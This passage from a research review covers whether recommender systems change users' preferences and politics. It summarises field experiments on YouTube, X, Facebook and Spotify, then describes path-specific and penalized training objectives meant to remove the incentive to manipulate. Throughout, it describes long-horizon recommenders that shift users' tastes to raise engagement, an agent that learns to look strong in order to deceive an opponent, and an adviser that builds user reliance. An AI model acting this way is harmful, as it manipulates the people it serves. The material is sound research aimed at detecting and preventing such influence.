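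Results from other experiments on variety are mixed. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which personalization also narrowed what individuals consumed, even in sections of the website that were not personalized, and another in which a recommender left individual variety the same or raised it. They also cite observational research in which Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave. If variety is why they stay, a recommender trained only on plays could narrow people's listening, whereas training it on retention would favor broadening it.

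### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both choices and attitudes in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which let them control what people saw without YouTube's cooperation. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

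In the first three experiments, each participant watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the last video and two opposed it. For the others, three shared it and one opposed it. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a random one. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session, which lasted 23 minutes on average, and again straight after it. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

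The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people picking at random from the slanted lists would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in viewing isn't evidence that their tastes changed.

The recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes, and their effect was detectable only in the third experiment, which had the largest sample. In that experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative about the minimum wage and made moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.04 in the gun-control experiment would be equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. Liu and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on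 the experiment, so they can rule out large immediate effects but not very small ones.

With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, so the experiments could detect persuasion when it occurred. With balanced recommendations, this difference was too small to detect. That may mean slanted recommendations help a first impression last, but the researchers would need to compare the two effects directly to establish this.

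The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole," the idea that a recommender leads people to ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing sequence had no detectable effect on anyone's attitudes compared with the constant one. Liu and colleagues had to construct the increasing sequence because the YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

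These experiments did not base recommendations on anyone's viewing history, so they can't show what a recommender could do once it had learned a user's type, as the recommender in the tampering simulation had.

### Switching ranked feeds off and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Besides using the platforms less and seeing more untrustworthy material, as described earlier, these users saw more political material on both platforms and less uncivil material on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes over the three months.

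The ranking may have affected participants' politics before the experiment, since they had already been using ranked feeds and removing a cause doesn't always remove its effects. For example, someone who learned to like jazz from a radio station won't lose the taste when the station closes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by switching some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and others from chronological to ranked. In the summer of 2023, when X let people choose either feed, the researchers asked 4,965 active American users which one they had been using, randomly assigned each person to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers did not need X's permission because anyone could switch feeds in the app.

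About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and the rest had been using the ranked feed. Switching some people in each group to the other feed shows the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. The effects below are in standard deviations, and each compares people who switched with similar people who didn't.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
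|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events (all questions) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no statistically significant effects. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted people's views enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Republicans and independents appear to account for nearly all of this change, although the sample was too small to be sure.

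Switching the algorithm off does not seem to simply reverse the effect of switching it on. If it did, the second column would show about −0.12 for views on policy and current events, and the published figures imply that chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap could still come from differences between the two groups of users, since people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

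#### Following as a lasting change

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by looking at whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological one and more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it showed no such change, because they kept following the same accounts. The researchers also compared the posts participants would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of these posts for people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This comparison relies on a small group who agreed to install a browser extension.

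This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a recommender can have a lasting effect on its users, but it is not quite evidence of a lasting change in taste. A follow stays in place until the user removes it, so one made in July still affects the feed in September. The user's opinions may have lasted only because posts from the followed accounts kept appearing. A recommender trained on a long horizon would be rewarded in either case, because later clicks count the same whether they result from new tastes or new follows.

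The experiment also can't show that X's algorithm had learned to change people. The formula Twitter published in 2023 combined predictions of immediate responses, so the result would be an example of the drift that can happen without any incentive to change people. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and that X could have changed the algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

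### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed on X and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The system treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In another, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Control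 groups used the same extension but saw their normal feeds.

In July and August 2024, 1,256 people completed the study, which had three days of normal use and then seven days of treatment. Before treatment, hostile posts made up about 11% of the average feed. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
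|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, rated while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth, the day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, rated while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The effect on warmth was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare its size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But that national change has lasted for years, whereas the researchers measured warmth only once after treatment, a day later. By then, the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared.

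The size of the effect is also uncertain. The second experiment changed exposure by about a quarter as much as the first, so if warmth changed in proportion to exposure, it should have dropped by about 0.5 degrees instead of 2.5. Hostile posts from one's own side may do more harm, or the estimate may be too high. The 95% confidence interval, from −4.8 to −0.2, is too wide to distinguish between these explanations.

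Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties, although their treatment lasted seven times as long. The two results are compatible, because switching from a chronological to a ranked feed also changes how much news, entertainment and activism a person sees, while the extension changed only the posts most likely to affect feelings about opponents. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed's content can change these feelings within a week, but they did not test whether X's own ranking had done so.

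#### Whether hostile users click more

In the tampering simulation, the recommender polarized people because polarized users clicked more. Piccardi and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence on whether real users behave this way, because the researchers also recorded likes and reposts. In the experiment that showed people more hostile posts, they liked 5.5% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.5% in the control group. In the experiment that showed people fewer, they liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that any effect would be small.

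That conclusion is too strong from a platform's point of view. The differences amount to roughly a fifth of all likes, while Pinterest launches changes that raise active users by 0.1%. An experiment of this size can't show whether hostility raises engagement by a commercially valuable amount, lowers it slightly or does nothing. Even a reliable increase might come from the posts rather than from a change in the reader.

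The simulation also assumed that seeing opponents' posts pushes people further towards their own side. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which more exposure to the other side increased polarization and another in which it reduced polarization. In a real recommender, this method might therefore work on some people and backfire on others.

### Why small and null effects are hard to interpret

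| Experiment | Length of treatment | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | About 23 minutes | Policy attitudes, from 0 to 1 | Mostly undetectable, 0.05 at most |
| Hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | +2.1 or −2.5 |
| Spotify podcasts (Holtz and colleagues) | 2 weeks | Variety of listening | −11.5% among listeners |
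| X's ranked feed, switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD |
| Facebook and Instagram, ranking switched off (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Political attitudes and polarization | None detected |

The longest experiment found no effect on attitudes and one of the shortest found a clear one, so length alone doesn't explain the results. But all of these treatments are short compared with the years that many people spend on a platform, and the eventual size of an effect depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by 0.005 SD a week, far too little for these experiments to detect, and a fraction d of the accumulated shift survives from each week to the next. Over time, the total approaches

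0.005 / (1 − d)

If half of the effect survives each week, the total never exceeds 0.01 SD, which is negligible. If 99% survives, the total approaches 0.5 SD, about four times the largest effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. Spotify's results resemble the first case, while the changes in which accounts people followed on X resemble the second. A short experiment can't distinguish the two cases unless it also measures how quickly its effects fade.

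People also learn about politics from television, news sites, friends and other apps. Gauthier and colleagues report that a quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news. For most of the others, a different feed changes only a small part of the political news they get. Someone who gets bored with a chronological feed may also spend that time on another app with a ranked feed, which would make the chronological and ranked groups more alike.

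These experiments are also limited because they changed what a few people saw and left the rest of the platform alone. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and video makers may produce more of them, and both the control and treated groups will see the result. Suppose ranking has made everyone 5 degrees colder towards the other party, 1 degree through the posts in their own feeds and 4 degrees through its effects on politicians, journalists and friends. Moving one person to a different feed would undo only the 1 degree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study, like nearly all research on YouTube, treats the supply of videos as fixed.

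This may partly explain why leaving a platform, which removes everyone's posts, can have effects that a change of ranking does not. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, whereas the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds detected no change.

As with the surveys of well-being, a tiny average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If a recommender moved only 1% of its users, but by a full standard deviation, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the average. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting samples of about 2,500, and they suggest that effects much smaller than those they could detect may never be measurable under controlled conditions. Platforms have enough users, but Carroll and colleagues point out that companies rarely let outsiders study manipulation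 by their recommenders, since the findings could damage the companies' reputations.

### Comparing horizons on real users

These experiments vary the degree of personalization, the political slant of the recommendations, the position of hostile posts, or whether the feed is ranked at all. None compares a long-horizon policy with a short-horizon one. They can therefore show that feeds sometimes affect people, but they can't test the central prediction of the argument about tampering, that training on a longer horizon makes the effect larger.

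Pinterest's live test of its video-feed recommender compared two time horizons, but the researchers reported only saves and viewing, which could have risen without any change in what people like.

A platform could run the missing experiment by combining that test with Google's method for measuring ad blindness. It would train two recommenders on the same reward, one with γ = 0 and one with a high γ, and assign each to a random group of users for several months. It would then show both groups the same randomly chosen items for a day. Since the items would be the same, any difference in clicks would have to come from how the two policies had changed the users or the mix of users who remained. To separate these effects, the platform would need to follow everyone it had originally assigned and ask both groups the same questions about their interests and opinions.

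## Training that ignores gains made by changing preferences

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 stops rewarding a recommender for changing users' tastes, but it also stops rewarding it for getting users to return. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove the first incentive and keep the second. They train the agent over a long horizon but exclude any reward it gains by changing certain parts of the world, such as a user's preferences.

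### Delicate state

The method divides the world into a delicate part and a robust part. The delicate part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are a likely example. A video service's bandwidth use is robust, because the company knows what it costs.

A reward can be hard to specify because there may be no ethical way to rank political views from worse to better, or because designers may believe that a ranking exists but not trust themselves to write it down. Sometimes the law rules a reward out. For example, it might be illegal market manipulation for a trading program to profit by deliberately moving a market price.

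Leaving preferences out of the reward formula doesn't solve the problem, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing them.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had not responded

A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward along permitted causal routes. To score a candidate action a, designers do the following:

1. They choose a default action, ā, and estimate the values that the delicate state would take after it. Call these values Z_ā.
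2. They work out what would follow from a if the delicate state took the values Z_ā anyway.
3. They add up the resulting rewards.

In symbols, the agent maximizes

E[U with action a and delicate state Z_ā]

where U is the total reward. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow from the agent's actions and the robust state into the delicate state. No path then runs from an action through the user's preferences to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over those preferences. The real user can still change, because the deletion affects only the model that calculates the score.

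The two worked examples from the beginning show what this training achieves. The table gives the value of each choice, assuming the user's taste is delicate and their probability of returning is not.

| Choice | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9, ordinary | γ = 0.9, path-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.50 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Solid item | 0.40 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Leave the taste alone | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
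| Change the taste | 0.30 | 7.50 | 4.80 |

The provocative item still earns 0.3 in the first round, but later rounds are now scored as if the user's taste had not changed, so each is worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. At every γ, the item therefore scores 0.2 less than leaving the taste alone. The long horizon still favors the solid item over clickbait, so the learner avoids both clickbait and changing the user's taste. With these numbers, adjusting γ alone could not achieve both.

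Myopic training removes far more incentives than path-specific training does. In the later paper on MONA, a form of myopic training, Farquhar and colleagues use the same test to prove that a MONA-trained agent has a control incentive over the state immediately after its action but not over any later state. An ordinary long-horizon agent can have a control incentive over all of these states. A path-specific agent keeps its incentive to influence later robust states, such as whether the user comes back.

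### Three ways to estimate the default

Designers need to know how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this:

- **A policy baseline.** Designers pick a trustworthy policy and simulate how people's preferences would change under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
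- **A state baseline.** They write a rule for how preferences usually develop, for example that people's interest in their favorite topic grows slightly each week.
- **A fixed state.** They record the user's preferences and assume that these stay the same, which is reasonable if preferences would otherwise change little.

The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, because such dependence would restore the incentive. An inaccurate estimate that meets this condition still removes the incentive, although it may lead to poor recommendations.

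The fixed-state approach includes a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's preferences. The recommender would still have an incentive to show people what they like, since that raises the predicted clicks.

The model has to predict what the user would click with their original preferences. Suppose a platform trains it on ordinary logs, in which people often see a calm political post followed by an angry one. If the first post makes people more likely to click the second, the model may learn this effect and reward the recommender for exploiting it. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. This would exclude the effect of earlier posts in the same series, but not of feeds the person had read for years beforehand.

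A policy baseline can in principle answer Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to frozen models, because it can include changes that the recommender didn't cause, such as interests that people pick up from friends. But the designers would then need to model how friends influence people, as well as how recommendations do.

### The ice-cream example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short path, or push the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

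| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | Reward of 0, and the person falls in | (No need) |

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the short path whatever the agent did. On that assumption, pushing achieves nothing and the short path is never worth taking, so the agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

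In this case, designers could have added a penalty for pushing people into rivers. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would score −1 and the long path would again be best. The path-specific objective produces the same behavior without anyone setting a penalty, which is useful when nobody knows what the penalty should be.

The agent does respond if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it barged by accident, it took the short path, because the fixed state was now the person's new position. This raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

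If a platform updates its record of each user's preferences every month, the recommender gains nothing within the month from changing those preferences, but any change it causes by accident becomes part of the next month's record. If the platform never updates the record, its recommendations will gradually stop matching what people want.

### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which population-based training had made users change faster. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change what people care about.

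The researchers changed the score that the outer loop used to choose which learners to copy. The new score measured how well each learner did with the interests its users would have had by default, rather than with their present interests. For the fixed state, these default interests were the users' initial interests. For the policy baseline, the researchers simulated a service that recommended articles at random. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

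They ran each version 100 times with different random seeds, for 2,000 steps. All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and users' loyalty changed about as fast as before. The calculation increased training time by less than 15%.

Context swapping, the earlier remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment, looked effective at first because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a restricted form of the policy baseline with two faults. Learners later return to the same copies, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The copies also diverge, so they become a poor guide to how a given set of users would have developed.

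The path-specific versions did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed users the same topics repeatedly. The new score could remove only the extra drift caused by selecting learners because they had changed their users' preferences.

The test conditions were also favorable, because the researchers knew every user's exact interests and the rules by which those interests changed. They could therefore calculate the default directly, whereas a platform would have to estimate both the interests and the rules.

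### The stability condition

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects of its other behavior are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state "stable" if these side effects do not harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

Computer security also distinguishes accidents from attacks. A program that makes people type a long command before it deletes their files protects them from accidents, but not from an intruder, who can type the command too. Removing the control incentive is like keeping the intruder out, so it helps only if accidents are already unlikely.

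Myopic training changed the user's taste as a side effect when the provocative item earned 0.6 on its first showing. Training with a path-specific objective would also change it, because at γ = 0.9 the objective would assign a value of 5.1 to that item and 5.0 to leaving the taste alone.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* points out that an incentive to influence one thing can systematically produce the same decisions as an incentive to influence another. Suppose outraged posts bring people back and also make their views more extreme. A recommender rewarded for return visits but not for extreme views would still show the posts.

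Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. But they note that this would fail if the content that best fits a person's present views also radicalizes them. Nobody can prove that a state is stable under every ordinary kind of behavior, although one example is enough to show that it is unstable. The field experiments give mixed evidence. Slanted recommendations on the copy of YouTube barely changed people's attitudes, but switching on X's ranked feed shifted users' political views.

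### Why experiments alone are not enough

Even a platform that could experiment freely on its users could not, in general, measure a path-specific objective. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved when experiments are enough, for causal models without hidden common causes. The effect of an action on an outcome is impossible to identify if and only if some variable W meets three conditions:

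- an open path leads from the action to W;
- an open path leads from W to the outcome;
- a blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

Their example is AZT, an early AIDS drug. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, and only the second path is blocked. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in the diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

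In a recommender, a return visit leads directly to more clicks, and it also exposes the person to material that may change their interests. The training objective needs to count the clicks that come directly from the visit and ignore those that come from changed interests.

Suppose half of a platform's users would return tonight if shown item A, and half would return if shown the default item B. Anyone who returns becomes interested in football. Tomorrow the platform offers a football video, and everyone who returned and is interested clicks on it. To score A, the platform has to know how many people would return after A and would also have become interested in football after B. If the same people return in both cases, half of users meet both conditions. If A brings back exactly the people whom B doesn't, no one does. An experiment comparing A and B produces identical data either way, because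 no one sees both items on the same night.

A simulator avoids this problem by running the same simulated user twice, once with each item. Researchers can also make further assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, or calculate a range that must contain the answer. In the football example, that range would be an unhelpful 0 to 50%. The problem disappears when an action's effects last only one step, because no intermediate state can create both kinds of path.

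### Ignoring losses as well as gains

A path-specific objective ignores every gain or loss that depends on a change in the delicate state, including those a designer would want to count. In the clickbait example, the table treated the chance of return as robust. But people may return less often because clickbait has made them distrust the service, and a designer might reasonably class trust as part of a person's state of mind. If the score holds the chance of return at 0.95 for both items, clickbait is worth 3.45 at γ = 0.9 and the solid item is worth 2.76, so the learner goes back to choosing clickbait.

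Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compare eight ways to judge an AI system whose users' preferences change, and find faults in all of them. They group path-specific objectives with those that judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. One of their examples, in which clickbait disillusions users, shows that such an objective can still lead to undesirable influence.

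Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. If he became one, he would come to hate the life. The assistant encourages him because doing so scores well by the preferences he would have kept without the assistant. His change of preferences doesn't improve the score, but the encouragement causes it anyway. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, because every optimal policy changes his preferences. Farquhar and colleagues would call it a side effect. The two groups define incentives differently but agree that the objective permits this kind of harm.

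The frozen version can also reinforce the preferences it records. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories and wants to see more of them when the company records his preferences. Judged by that record, the best policy keeps him believing and draws him back if he starts to lose interest. Recording his preferences again later may not help, since he would give the same answers.

The method also blocks welcome changes. It gives no credit for creating a new taste, whether through a provocative item or an introduction to chamber music. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports an extreme case in two small games. In the first, an army that is strong 90% of the time decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent watches and decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent always defends so that it looks strong. A path-specific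 agent, which gets no credit for influencing the opponent, learns to retreat when it is weak.

In the second game, the agent could score only by telling another player something useful. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because influencing the other player was the whole task. An agent trained with a different method, which checked each new policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones, learned to report honestly. That check tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games, and it needed a precise definition of deception. A language course or a service that recommends books to curious readers is in a similar position to the agent in this game, since much of its value lies in changing people.

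*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline policy. Unlike a path-specific objective, this limit would also apply to side effects. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that gets more approval for the same answer from a user who has come to rely on it. In this model, capping the influence of each message does not remove the incentive to build reliance if the cap leaves room to do so. Without a cap, the adviser stops building reliance at a level of 1/3 when γ = 0.6 and 8/9 when γ = 0.9. If the extra approval disappears, the adviser has no reason to build reliance, however long its horizon.

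A platform could combine the two approaches by removing the reward for changing people's preferences and limiting how much they change. For either approach, it would have to measure preferences it can't observe directly and predict how they would have developed under a different policy.

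## Estimating preference shifts and deciding which ones are harmful

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to predict how a new policy would change users' preferences, using records that platforms already keep. Slides for their conference talk divide the work into monitoring, quantifying and optimizing. A platform could estimate the shifts a new policy would cause, flag the unwanted ones, and train the recommender to avoid them, all before showing the policy to any real user.

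### Learning a user model from logs

Each log entry contains a slate, which is the set of items on offer, and the item the user picked. The logs don't contain preferences, so Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, called a choice model. In theirs, the probability that a user picks item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x)

As before, u is the user's preferences, x is the item, and u·x is the item's value to the user. The number β measures how reliably the user picks what they value most. At β = 0, the user picks at random from the slate.

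A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates their preferences at the next step. The choice model converts this estimate into a predicted choice from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. To simulate a new policy, the platform then does the following:

1. It gives the network the user's real history and gets an estimate of their present preferences.
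2. It has the new policy produce the next slate.
3. It draws a simulated choice from that slate, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to the first step.

Averaging many such runs shows where the policy would be likely to take the user.

The choice model is necessary because different preferences can produce the same behavior. Suppose someone picks football over cooking 73% of the time. She may value football one point more and choose with β = 1, or value it half a point more and choose with β = 2. The logs would look the same, so the estimate of her preferences depends on what the researchers assume about β.

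Carroll and colleagues tested a choice model with the wrong values of β. The estimates were still nearly as good as those computed with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, although larger errors in β made them worse. Worse choice models also predicted choices less accurately, which a platform could check in its own data. But this check can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices, as in the football example. The choice model treats every pick as a sign of what the user values, so it would count videos watched on impulse as evidence of preferences.

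Many users in the logs have already spent years with earlier recommenders. To find out how a different policy would have affected them from the start, the researchers trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later behavior. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have changed under the other policy.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they consider reasonably trustworthy, and flag policies whose effects differ greatly from these. They don't try to define a harmful shift. The method is deliberately cautious, and it will sometimes flag a harmless or welcome change.

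One option is to treat the user's initial preferences as safe and any departure from them as suspicious. The researchers call this very crude, since people's tastes change for many good reasons. The other option is to use "natural preference shifts." Ideally, these are the ways a person's preferences would change if they could see and consider everything in the catalogue. Nobody has data on such a person, so the researchers instead use the changes that would occur under random recommendations.

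Random recommendations prevent the recommender from steering anyone, but they reproduce whatever mix of items the catalogue contains, so they aren't neutral. If most of a site's videos were angry, a drift towards angry videos would count as natural.

To compare a policy's effects with a safe shift, the researchers use

D = Σ average of (x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe)

The sum runs over all time steps. x_t is the item the user picks under the policy, u_t is the user's preferences under the policy, and u_t^safe is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a feed turns a cooking fan into a football fan. She watches a match that is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 with her safe preferences. That step adds 0.7 to D.

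D measures how much of a user's engagement depends on the change in their preferences. The researchers call it a distance, but it can be negative if the items suit the safe preferences better than the actual ones. It can also miss changes in preferences. If the same feed made the woman lose interest in gardening without showing her any gardening items, D would stay the same because it counts only the items she picked.

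### The penalized objective

The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of D for each safe shift from ordinary engagement:

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

Each D contains the engagement term, so this can be rearranged as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3. The recommender then scores highest by recommending items that suit the user's actual preferences, their original preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The last two terms resemble path-specific objectives. The first is ordinary engagement, so the recommender can still gain by changing users' preferences, but it scores lower on the other two if the change leads users to items they would not otherwise have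 valued.

### A simulation in which manipulation pays

The researchers needed to know users' true preferences to check their estimates, so they tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preferences are a point on a circle, as is each item, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their points. An item is worth 1 if it exactly matches the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them, and −1 if it is on the opposite side of the circle.

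The users start with preferences around 130°. The researchers made users' choices more consistent near two points on the circle, with β reaching peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If two items are equally common in the slate, a user at 80° is 2.7 times as likely to pick one that perfectly matches their preference as one at a right angle to it, while a user at 270° is 55 times as likely. A recommender can therefore get much more engagement by moving users to 270°, as in Russell's argument that predictable users are more profitable.

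The simulated users' preferences change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users tend to adopt preferences that let them enjoy what they expect to see, while still giving most weight to their present preferences. For example, someone who expects a feed full of football becomes more likely to start liking football. Users also have to pick something from every slate, so a recommender can't lose them by showing them things they dislike.

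Carroll and colleagues trained short-horizon recommenders with γ = 0 and long-horizon ones with γ = 0.99. They first let the recommenders learn directly from the simulated users and calculated the scores using the true rules governing how the users' preferences changed. The table gives the total value of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Training | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Combined score |
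|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by shifting users' preferences far from where they began and concentrating them in one region of the circle. What users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but much less.

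The penalty kept users of the long-horizon recommender closer to both safe shifts. The recommender's combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Because penalized training maximizes that score, the increase mainly shows that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that the users were better off.

Penalizing the long-horizon recommender reduced its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalized recommender also got less engagement than the ordinary short-horizon one. Platforms launch changes for gains of a fraction of a percent, so few would accept such a loss voluntarily. The loss might be much smaller on a real service, though, because the researchers designed this simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

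The penalty also raised the short-horizon recommender's engagement, from 5.71 to 6.20. This is possible because neither short-horizon version maximizes total engagement. The researchers describe the penalized version's behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

#### When the platform has to estimate the scores

A real platform wouldn't know its users' true preferences or how they change. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using only the model they had learned from logs to train and score the long-horizon recommenders. They then compared the estimated scores with the true ones.

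| Long-horizon recommender trained in the learned model | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well as before, and the learned model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But the model more than doubled the score of the unpenalized recommender, the one a platform would most need to detect. Judged by natural preferences, the items users picked under that recommender were worth −1.83, but the model estimated +1.48. A platform could use such estimates to choose between two very different policies, but a positive score doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

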